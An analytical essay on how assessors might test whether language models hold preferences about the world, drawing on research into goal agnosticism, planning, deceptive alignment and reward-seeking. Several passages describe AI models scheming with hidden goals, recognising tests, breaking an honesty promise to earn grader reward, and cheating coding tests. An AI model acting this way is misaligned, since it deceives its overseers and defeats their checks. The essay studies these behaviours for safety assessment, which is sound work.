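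A network can play legal moves without preferring some positions to others. To test for a preference, the assessor could use positions with two different checkmates and erase the piece that delivers the one the network favors. If the network's score concerns the recorded game, the network should switch to the other checkmate. If the score is tied to a particular written move, the network should keep favoring that move. The assessor can also use records that never include #, the symbol for checkmate, to test whether the score is tied to that symbol. A network that aims at checkmate should still favor it in those games.

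### A described position or the actual board

*Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (Wentworth, 2023) discusses a conversation in which a user types that they need to shut the AI system down and the system replies that it won't resist. Wentworth objects to treating this reply as evidence that the system would accept a shutdown, as some readers do, because nobody tried to shut anything down. A user who wanted to shut the system down would press a reset button or stop the process, and what matters is how the system would respond to that.

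He proposes a better experiment for a system that makes plans and carries them out with tools. The researcher pauses the system, writes "the user is trying to shut me down" where it normally stores its observations, and lets it continue. The researcher then checks what it plans and whether it acts on the plan. For a character in a story, a narrator would describe what the character sees the user doing, and the model would write what the character does next, which would be evidence about the character.

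In the chess example, suppose the record shows checkmate but the camera shows that the arm has dropped the checkmating rook. The model should have the arm put the rook back if its objective is about the wooden board, but it has nothing left to do if its objective is only about the recorded game.

However, the camera's report is also text, so the model's objective might only be to make the report match the record. To test this, the assessor could offer an easier command that overwrites the report. If the model uses this command while the rook is still on the floor, its objective concerns the report. If it puts the rook back instead, it is at least behaving as if its objective concerns the board, though it might still be predicting what a conscientious operator would do.

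### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another approach is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the system stops working toward it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn it down if he knew the car would be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction was a side effect.

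Researchers applied the test to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end once it had the coin.

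Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. But the test gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

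This problem is worse for a predictor. The assessor can only tell the model that an outcome is guaranteed by changing its input, which also changes what text fits. A character in a story who was trying to make someone say "banana" would stop once they had said it, so a model that only produces fitting text would write the character that way too. The assessor therefore needs to know how people or characters in such texts usually behave. If the model has a preference beyond producing text that fits, its output should depart from this baseline in the same direction across many unrelated texts.

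### Conditional and unconditional preferences

The *FAQ* describes porby's machine with a switch, which combines two systems, the inactive InertBot and the destructive DevilBot. The machine's preferences are conditional on the switch, but once DevilBot is running, it will probably stop anyone from switching it off.

A thermostat's preferences are likewise conditional on its setting. porby would call a thermostat goal agnostic "in an uninteresting way" if we consider it apart from any setting. A thermostat set to 72 degrees is not goal agnostic, because the setting gives it a temperature to maintain.

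A preference can also be unconditional and still be outweighed by other preferences. porby imagines valuing garlic at 1,000, cheese at 100 and bread at −1. Garlic bread is then worth 999, so porby would choose it over cheese. porby would still dislike bread, and would choose garlic alone over garlic bread. The example was a reply to someone who had proposed an AI system that feels something like nausea at experimenting on humans but can act in spite of it. porby argued that this aversion would still be unconditional.

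An assessor should look for unconditional preferences in close decisions, where a small preference changes probabilities the most. Suppose a chess predictor has a preference for exchanging queens that adds 0.2 to the log odds of any queen exchange. This raises a probability of 50% to 55%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.2%. If the preference appears for every kind of player, it is unconditional within chess. If it appears only for players who like exchanges, the network may just be predicting them accurately. Either way, the preference concerns recorded games, so it wouldn't count against goal agnosticism unless it extended to the outside world.

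### Where the system ends

The verdict on the thermostat changes when we include its setting in the system. Similarly, porby says that a network can be goal agnostic even though its training algorithm is not, because the algorithm has a preference about something outside itself, the network. A character in the text that the network writes may not be goal agnostic either. The assessor has to say whether the verdict applies to the network, the training algorithm or the character.

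*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that including a system's origins can also change whether it counts as an agent. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat combined with the process that created it is an agent. The paper also counts most systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents only when combined with their training process, because their learned behavior is fixed after training. Ward and colleagues, by contrast, argue that GPT-4 can adapt to changes described in its prompt. A network with fixed weights can adapt in this sense only if information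 about the change reaches its input.

In current AI assistants, the hardest boundary to draw is between the network and the character it plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that networks learn to simulate many characters while training on prediction, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. It describes two opposing views of what else the network might contain. On the "masked shoggoth" view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. On the "operating system" view, the network only works out what the Assistant would probably do, and any goals belong to the Assistant. The researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their model explains. Anthropic's summary of the work leaves open whether later training also gives networks goals beyond producing plausible text.

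Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that training encouraged this goal, and think the network selected a goal that would suit an AI character with a secret. An assessor might find an internal representation of paperclips that caused the answer, but that representation would be part of how the network writes the character.

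To find out whether a goal belongs to the network, the assessor can have the network write as other characters, such as the user or a historical figure, and check whether the goal affects them too. A goal that appears only in the Assistant's words probably belongs to the Assistant. But a network might pursue its own goal only through the Assistant because only the Assistant has access to tools, and this test would miss that.

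*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* gives another reason to treat the Assistant differently from other characters. A model playing John F. Kennedy can't sign a check or phone his wife, so if it tries to act in the world, it will soon get results that don't fit the role. A model playing the Assistant does have users, a Python interpreter and memory files. The essay argues that this kind of evidence favors accurate self-models, which is a good reason to expect the Assistant to be more stable than Kennedy. It doesn't settle whether the Assistant's goals are also the network's.

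### A predictor asked to play strong chess

Suppose someone gives a predictor the beginning of a game between two grandmasters and uses its predictions as moves. porby accepts that a predictor could beat humans this way, and that describing the resulting player as having preferences about the board is useful, because a strong move is a better guess at its next output than a terrible move or a recipe. But porby doubts that the player has a deep desire to win, and suggests that it is closer to "an oddly shaped machine trying to reproduce a chess game log".

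These descriptions predict different behavior in a hopeless position. A system that cared only about winning would play on, since the opponent might still blunder. A predictor should resign about as often as grandmasters do. Resigning would rule out a single-minded drive to win, but not the ordinary desire to win that human players have, since they also resign.

A more informative test keeps the rules and board the same but uses games in which one player is trying to lose, such as a parent playing against a small child. The predictor should now favor bad moves for that player. If it favors winning moves more often than such parents do, and does the same for other kinds of player, the bias toward winning probably belongs to the predictor itself. If the bias disappears, the predictor together with its grandmaster prompt can usefully be described as having the objective of winning, but the predictor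 alone can't.

porby compares the predictor with a system that uses unlimited computing power to find whatever actions minimize its chance of losing to a human, with no other considerations. Both would win at chess, but the second might also do great harm outside the game. porby concedes that a predictor with the same computing power could output the same harmful actions. The difference is that someone would have to give it a prompt that called for them.

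### When tokens operate tools

When a model's tokens control a robot arm or a computer, a preference over tokens affects the world. Suppose a model has learned from old logs to end every job with a backup command. The backups will eventually fill the disk, but that doesn't mean the model prefers full disks.

The assessor can apply Kenton and colleagues' definition by changing what the commands do. For example, "backup" could delete the copy and "delete" could make one, with the resulting list of files included in the model's input. If the model continues to write "backup", its preference is for the command, but if it learns to write "delete" instead, its preference is for the copy, or at least for the copy appearing in the list. A preference over tokens is a preference about the world only if the model chooses the tokens for their effects.

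A model that prefers writing the backup command and a model that prefers having copies can both fill a disk, but they respond differently if the owner tries to stop them by blocking the command. The first will keep writing the command to no effect, while the second may look for another way to make copies.

A predictor might also look for another way if it is continuing the log of a determined engineer. In that case, the predictor, its prompt and its tools together have a preference about the world, even if the predictor has none by itself. Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a system should assess all three together.

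### Goals that are almost always active

A conditional goal can still be active almost all the time. Suppose a network pursues a harmful goal whenever its input contains the letter "e". The goal is conditional because some inputs don't trigger it, but nearly every English prompt does.

Later training may produce a less extreme version of this. porby suspects that it can build in the values of a helpful assistant, so that they no longer depend on anything explicit in the prompt. Users can still find unusual prompts that get around these values, which suggests that they aren't unconditional, but porby grants that the assistant character persists across a wide range of prompts.

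porby's definition deals with the harmful case through its other requirement, that dangerous optimization be negligibly rare in a random sample of the system's behavior. The network triggered by "e" fails if its goal is dangerous enough. The machine that joins InertBot and DevilBot also fails, since half of its settings produce DevilBot. porby compares a broad language model to a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which is DevilBot.

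This is a good reply, but it leaves open which inputs to sample from. A trigger phrase might appear on one web page in a billion, so the goal is very rare if the inputs are random web pages. If a company then includes the phrase in the standing instructions for its product, every conversation will trigger the goal. porby also acknowledges that a model can meet the definition even if dangerous behavior is easy to produce on purpose.

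A model with a milder preference can meet both requirements. Suppose a model steers users toward one brand of phone in every chat, but not when it continues other kinds of text. It isn't a dangerous optimizer, and its preference is conditional on the chat format, so it could count as goal agnostic even though the preference affects nearly everyone who uses the model.

An assessor also cannot confirm by sampling alone that the probability is negligible in porby's sense. If a million random samples contain no dangerous behavior, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about three in a million. porby compares a negligible probability to the chance of guessing a hashed text, which is about 1 in 10⁷⁷ if the hash has 256 bits. Any claim that a network meets that standard has to rest on how the network works or how its developers trained it. Sampling can estimate how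 often a preference is active for a particular source of inputs, which is more useful than just calling the preference conditional.

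## Comparing the internal verdict with behavior and training incentives

A network can be a mesa-optimizer and still have no preference about the world, but this is hard to show for a particular network. Researchers can trace only part of what a large network computes, so an assessor can't yet decide from internal tests alone and also has to consider how the network behaves and what its training rewarded.

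### One set of outputs, many mechanisms

Two programs can play tic-tac-toe identically but choose their moves in different ways. One searches every continuation before each move. The other looks up its move in a table, which its author filled in by running the first program once on every position. The table is small because the game has only a few thousand positions. The two programs agree on all of them, so no test of their moves can tell the programs apart.

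Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, far too many for a network with 100 million weights to store in a table. If such a network plays well in positions that no one has seen before, the assessor can conclude that it computes its moves somehow. But it could compute them with rules of thumb, so the size of the task rules out only pure memorization.

Behavior also fits too many objectives, including the trivial utility function that rewards a system for whatever it does. In the *FAQ*, porby instead infers that a system is at least weakly goal agnostic if nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world. This standard is demanding because failing to find such a description doesn't show that none exists.

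A proposed objective is informative only if it predicts behavior that the assessor hasn't yet seen. The trivial utility function fails this test, since it implies nothing about a move until the network has made it.

No assessor can try every input, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens. Behavioral evidence can still refute the claim that a model has an unconditional preference. Such a preference has to be present for every kind of input, so it is enough to find one kind where careful measurement shows no trace of it. But no number of samples can rule out a preference that depends on a trigger the assessor can't produce, such as a real news story from a year after the assessment.

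The network may also detect that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives examples from models trained with reinforcement learning. In one, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preferences and a user's as a test, and submitted the code that the user would prefer. A predictor could produce the same effect without any motive, because a text that looks like a safety test usually continues with a safe answer.

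### Why loss on each token does not reward steering

A predictor that steered its text would favor words that make the rest easier to predict. Suppose a sentence can continue with either of two words, and each follows in half of the training texts. After the first word, the rest of the text is formulaic and adds 10 nats to the loss on average (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). After the second word, the rest adds 40 nats. Training on fixed text does not reward the network for favoring the first word, because its predictions don't change which word comes next. The loss is lowest when the network gives each word a probability of one half.

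If the network gives the two words 60% and 40% instead of 50% each, its average loss on that word rises by about 0.020 nats, from 0.693 to 0.714. Its predictions don't change the training text, so half of the texts still continue with the second word, and the later words still add 25 nats of loss on average. The shift therefore doesn't reduce later loss, and gradient descent pushes the probabilities back toward 50%.

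The result would be very different if the training program sampled the word from the network's own probabilities, let the text continue from there, and scored the network on the whole text. Moving from 50/50 to 60/40 would still add 0.020 nats to the average loss on the word itself, but it would reduce the average loss on the rest of the text from 25 nats to 22.

porby uses a similar contrast to distinguish a network that is good at predicting from one that wants to predict well. The second kind would make some predictions in order to improve later ones. Its only means of doing so would be to bias its outputs, perhaps toward words that are almost as likely and carry a hidden signal. Next-token loss penalizes that bias and offers no compensation. Reinforcement learning that gave points for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode would permit it.

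The penalty for a bias grows roughly with the square of the bias, so a small bias is penalized very little. Probabilities of 51% and 49% add only 0.0002 nats to the loss, a hundredth of what 60% and 40% add. So the loss does not reward a network for steering, but it also does little to remove a slight bias that arises for some other reason.

An assessor can test for steering by collecting forks like this one from text that the network hasn't seen. The assessor then compares the average probability that the network gives to the more predictable branch with how often the writers took that branch. With 10,000 forks at even odds, chance moves the observed share by about half a percentage point, so a ten-point bias would be clear but a quarter-point bias couldn't be distinguished from chance. Networks can be miscalibrated for reasons other than steering, so the assessor should also include forks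 where both branches are equally predictable.

The argument assumes that predictions don't affect the text being predicted. This is true in training, but people may act on a deployed predictor's output. A widely read forecast of a bank run could cause the run, while a forecast of calm could prevent it, so either forecast could come true. porby grants that nothing in training has to determine which one the predictor gives, but expects the context to narrow the choice. In eight runs of a prompt about predicting its own prediction, a model answered "mirror" three times, "consistency" twice, and "reflection", "convergence" and "unity" once each, all of which suited the subject. porby argues that when training incentives leave the choice between self-fulfilling predictions open, a predictor would choose differently in different contexts unless it already had a consistent preference.

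### Computing ahead without steering

Training does reward a network for preparing for later tokens inside its activations. Later positions use attention to read what the network computed at earlier ones, so the loss on the fiftieth token depends partly on the computation at the tenth. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make that earlier computation more useful. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which this could look like planning:

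- **Pre-caching:** the network computes something at one position that is useless there but helps at a later position.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the network computes something because it helps with the current prediction, and it happens to help later as well.

To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained some networks "myopically", by blocking the gradient from the loss at each position to the activations at earlier positions. A myopic network can still use those earlier activations, but training never adjusts how it computes them to reduce the later losses.

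They first designed a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch. When the switch is off, the right output is x. When it is on, the right output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can do this if it computes each sine as the number arrives, before later switches determine whether the result is needed. The switch was on at only 1% of positions, so about 90% of the sines were never needed. The ordinary network still computed them, and its scaled loss was 0.096. The myopic network's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

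Pre-caching mattered much less in natural language. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. Its loss was 5.33 without access to any earlier position, so most of the benefit of earlier text came from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues also continued training Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the largest.

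Later work supports the distinction. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines the features of the language model Gemma 2 and a linear map trained to predict tokens several positions ahead. It reports that the features most involved in pre-caching contributed less to the map's predictions than other features did. Much of what a probe can read about later tokens is therefore probably a by-product of predicting the next one. How far ahead a network computes also depends on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the computation before an output mostly concerned the next few tokens when networks learned artificial grammars, but held considerable information about more distant tokens when they learned to find paths.

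In all these cases, the network prepares for a text that its predictions can't change. In a rollout, though, preparation can influence the text. Text that is about to mention a rabbit often contains words that lead up to it, so a model that anticipates "rabbit" will correctly give those words more probability. Once the program samples them, "rabbit" becomes more likely. The model thus helps bring about the word it anticipated, although its training rewarded only accurate probabilities.

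Even so, Wu and colleagues' results show that training can reduce accuracy on one token to improve accuracy on later ones. They trained another network that took its earlier positions' activations from the trained ordinary network, so it could use all its own computation to predict the current token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seems to raise the ordinary network's loss on the current one by about 0.02 nats. porby's argument that the optimizer can't respond to the later benefits of a worse prediction now therefore applies to the network's outputs but not to its activations.

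### Chess, antichess and leaked preferences

The prediction loss also affects which preferences a network can express. porby imagines a predictor trained on the games of two players, one playing ordinary chess and the other antichess, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. Suppose the antichess player's preferences influence the predictions for an ordinary game, lowering the probability of a move that the ordinary player is certain to make from 100% to 90%. The loss on that move rises from zero to about 0.105 nats (−ln 0.9), and gradient descent weakens this influence. In antichess games, the same preferences improve the predictions, so training strengthens them there. The predictor ends up with preferences that depend on which game it is predicting.

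porby then widens the training data to include go, every other game, players of all skill levels, the rest of human writing, computer programs and records of physical experiments. With each addition, fewer preferences fit everything in the data, and a preference that doesn't fit raises the loss somewhere. porby concludes that the chance of an unconditional preference developing gradually is effectively zero. A network trained only on human behavior might retain some preferences that literally all humans share, which porby would not mind.

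The strength of this pressure depends on how often a leak happens. If a leak raises the loss by 0.105 nats each time but its trigger occurs once in a million tokens, the average increase is about 10⁻⁷ nats per token. This is about a millionth of the amount by which ordinary training lowered GPT-2's loss compared with myopic training. If the component responsible for the leak lowers the loss on other predictions by even 0.001 nats per token, training will tend to keep it, at least until gradient descent switches it off in the cases where it raises the loss.

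But the average understates the pressure. Whenever the trigger appears, the gradient for that token has its full size. In a training run of a trillion tokens, the trigger would appear about a million times, which gives gradient descent many chances to learn the exception. A trigger that occurs once in a trillion tokens would lead to about one correction, and a trigger that is absent from the data would lead to none.

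I find porby's argument convincing for unconditional preferences, because they would affect predictions constantly. It is much weaker for preferences with rare triggers. For inputs far outside the training data, porby expects mostly noise, with some "islands" where the network behaves like one agent or another, and sees no reason for these agents to share a goal.

The argument also requires broad data. Suppose developers train a new network only on copying the chess moves of an existing predictor. Nothing in that training constrains what the network does with other inputs, so porby thinks it has far more room for unconditional preferences. Even so, porby wouldn't expect it to become a single-minded chess maximizer, since it learned by imitation. An assessor who relies on the prediction loss therefore also needs to know what text the developers used.

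### A predictor with a hidden goal

The chess argument works only if a preference affects the predictions. A network that has a goal in the outside world, and represents that training will change it if it predicts badly, might predict well to protect that goal. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment in 2019 and listed three conditions for it. The network's objective has to extend beyond the next update to its weights. The network has to represent that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. It also has to expect the threat of modification to end eventually, for example when training does.

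porby accepts that some setting of the weights would produce such a network, but doubts that gradient descent would find it. The *FAQ* describes what porby considers the most probable route:

1. A mesa-optimizer whose target is trivially easy to change turns out to be an extremely good way to predict, and gradient descent finds it.
2. Further training strengthens this process until a huge share of all predictions depends on it.
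3. The process becomes capable of recognizing that it is in training, but doesn't yet use this ability.
4. Its target changes from predicting the text to something else, with good predictions as a means, so quickly that gradient descent can't push back.

porby's first doubt is about whether training tends to produce such an easily retargeted process at all. Wentworth's argument from compactness gives some reason to expect one, but nobody has yet traced one in a network trained only to predict. This doubt is reasonable, though evidence from small networks can't settle what much larger ones would learn.

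The second doubt concerns the speed of the change. If the target shifted gradually, a partly changed target would spoil some predictions, and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues' account suggests that a wrong objective can still develop without harming performance if it agrees with the right one throughout training, as with the maze agent that seeks red things. Such agreement is harder to achieve for a broad predictor, because its loss compares a whole set of probabilities with the actual text at every position. A substitute objective would have to give nearly the right probabilities across fiction, computer code and laboratory records.

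porby also doubts that the changed process would still predict as well as before, because its task is now more complex. It has to make the same predictions and also work out why it should make them. Wu and colleagues' figure of 0.02 nats gives a very rough idea of what diverting computation can cost. If hidden reasoning used as much capacity at every position as GPT-2 uses to prepare for later tokens, its average cost would be nearly 200,000 times that of the leak with the one-in-a-million trigger. Gradient descent would have a strong reason to remove it.

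A hidden optimizer's extra reasoning might raise its loss too little to matter, either because a large network has capacity to spare or because the optimizer reasons about its situation only occasionally and otherwise predicts in the ordinary way. The outcome of training would then depend, as Hubinger argued, on whether gradient descent more easily reaches the hidden optimizer or the ordinary predictor. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning cannot penalize a model's wrong motive if the model correctly anticipates what its grader will reward.

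porby thinks the danger also depends on how much room a network has between its input and its output. As an extreme case, the *FAQ* imagines a network that contains an entire simulated world, in which a hero spends years on a quest to retrieve each prediction. Someone in that world could easily develop a goal and guess the nature of their reality. A current transformer has far less room, and training tends to put any part of it that doesn't help with prediction to some other use. An assessor should therefore be more cautious about unusual designs that allow a lot of internal computation for each prediction.

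On balance, porby's case against a hidden goal is good when applied to an ordinary transformer trained on varied text. But it is an argument about which paths training is likely to take, so it can't support a probability as low as that of guessing a hashed text. porby says toy experiments couldn't prove that future models are goal agnostic, but would like to see researchers try to produce a hidden goal in small predictors. If they succeeded without much contrivance, that would be important evidence against porby's view.

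### Verdicts for different combinations

The table shows how the internal, behavioral and incentive profiles can combine. Two of its examples are real networks that earlier experiments traced in detail, and the rest are hypothetical.

| Internal profile | Behavioral profile | Incentive profile | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb, with no search | Suits each context | Predict varied text | A predictor that relies on stored patterns | Not a mesa-optimizer, and goal agnostic |
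| Reduces an error on the context | Fits a new rule to each sequence | Predict varied sequences | The multilayer networks of von Oswald and colleagues | Mesa-optimizer in a broad sense, with no sign of a preference about the world |
| Searches for good moves, then adjusts for the player | Plays well as a grandmaster and badly as a parent who wants to lose | Predict varied players and other text | A broad predictor that can play chess | Mesa-optimizer, and goal agnostic |
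| Rules of thumb, with no search | Shows one person's preferences on every input | Predict one person | porby's perfect predictor of a particular human | Not a mesa-optimizer, and not goal agnostic |
| Searches for ways to reach a goal in the world, and predicts as a means | Matches a good predictor until it has an opportunity | Predict varied text | The hidden-goal predictor | Mesa-optimizer, and not goal agnostic |
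| Builds paths and selects among them | Solves puzzles, usually by short routes | Earn reward for outcomes | The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues | Mesa-optimizer, to which arguments from the prediction loss don't apply |

The broad chess predictor does search, and a test that replaced the search's target might succeed, but the model uses the search to make whatever prediction the context calls for. Training did not reward it for consistently favoring wins over losses across contexts.

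The hidden-goal predictor could behave the same as the harmless network in every test, and developers could have trained both on the same data with the same loss. To tell them apart, an assessor would have to trace where the search gets its target. In the harmless network, the target should come from the context and change when the context changes. In the hidden-goal network, some part of the target would stay the same across contexts and would help explain why the network predicts at all. Nobody can yet carry out this test on a large language model, so the preference for the harmless verdict rests mainly on the arguments about training.

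The verdict "not a mesa-optimizer" is also harder to establish for a real network than for the examples in the table, whose mechanisms are specified. An assessor can usually report only that the tests found no search.

A "goal agnostic" system can still be harmful. A reader of the *FAQ* pointed out that a powerful system without goals of its own might do vast and irreversible damage because nothing in it checks the consequences. porby agreed but classed this as accidental misuse, since the people involved would have failed to direct the system to be careful about irreversible actions.

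### How reinforcement learning changes the verdict

The arguments based on prediction loss no longer apply once developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The training program samples tokens from the model, keeps them in the text, and scores the result. When a model writes code, an early choice that makes the tests easier to pass can earn more reward even if that choice is rare in human code. Training can therefore favor the kind of steering that next-token loss penalizes.

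The freedom this gives a model depends on the reward. porby compares two ways of training a simulated two-legged figure to move. One gives it 100 points if it crosses a distant line and nothing otherwise, so flopping across or using a bug to fly sideways would earn as much as walking. The other also rewards humanlike movement at every step, which rules out most of the strange solutions. porby considers a distant, sparse reward more dangerous for a language model than for an untrained network, because the language model is already capable enough to find ways to earn it.

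Reinforcement learning can also spread a habit that nobody chose to reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers begin by considering what the grader will check, and these answers succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each kind of answer grew in proportion to its success rate, the habit would appear in 23% of answers after one round and 61% after ten. The Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the change in each round as the covariance between the habit and success, divided by average success. In the first round, this is 0.016 divided by 0.52, or about three percentage points.

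*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small simulated policy. Even though the reward depended only on the quality of each action, a trait that correlated with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively with quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change. This limit rules out few traits in language models, because a model trained to predict varied text can write as almost any kind of character and so starts with at least a trace of most traits.

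An assessment made before reinforcement learning is still a useful starting point. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's alignment-relevant behavior at that stage predicted its later behavior, but that the frequency of a behavior could change dramatically. Predictions improved when the developers combined a behavior's initial frequency with the advantage the reward function gave it. An assessor who wants to forecast the effect of further training therefore also needs to see the reward function.

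Researchers are trying to make such forecasts more systematic. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to help developers find which pressure is responsible for an unwanted trait and act on it. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure. Training reinforces a habit that suits one task only on that task, but it can reinforce reasoning about how to earn reward on all of them. With enough variety, this reasoning can come to dominate in the toy model even if it was very rare at first.

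Højmark and colleagues looked for this kind of change in a real model. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as the model's users, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy uses the style its grader supposedly prefers more often than the other copy does, the model is following the grader's preferences over the other authority's.

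This design avoids two problems. A preference stated in the prompt might look like a test to the model, so the researchers put it in training documents. They also found that a model told about only one authority's preference might assume that the others shared it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favor it too. The documents therefore describe two authorities with opposing preferences. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority each time.

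They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could complete its work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents claimed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they claimed it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader on matters of style more often as training progressed, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

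This is good evidence that reinforcement learning changed what the model's behavior depends on, but it doesn't show what the late checkpoint ultimately prefers. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, and their measure doesn't distinguish the two. A model of the second kind would be similar to the hidden-goal predictor, except that reinforcement learning can directly reward the reasoning involved. The results also cover only coding tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that some feature of the documents favored one authority.

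A reward-seeking model may behave exactly as its developers intended, but for the wrong reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on a coding task by writing the expected test results into its program, but refrains because a grader would probably notice. Conversely, an agent in a boat-racing game goes in circles to collect points without any concept of reward. An assessor who counts only instances of cheating would pass the first system and fail the second, although only the first represents its grader.

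Training can also change the internal profile. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to cheat in from those that are harder, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward, so the representation contributed to both. Tests on the network before reinforcement learning could have missed this representation or found that it had no such effect.

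However, reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. The two models and their training differ in too many ways to say why. An assessor therefore can't reach a new verdict just from knowing that developers used reinforcement learning, and has to repeat the internal and behavioral tests on the version to be deployed.
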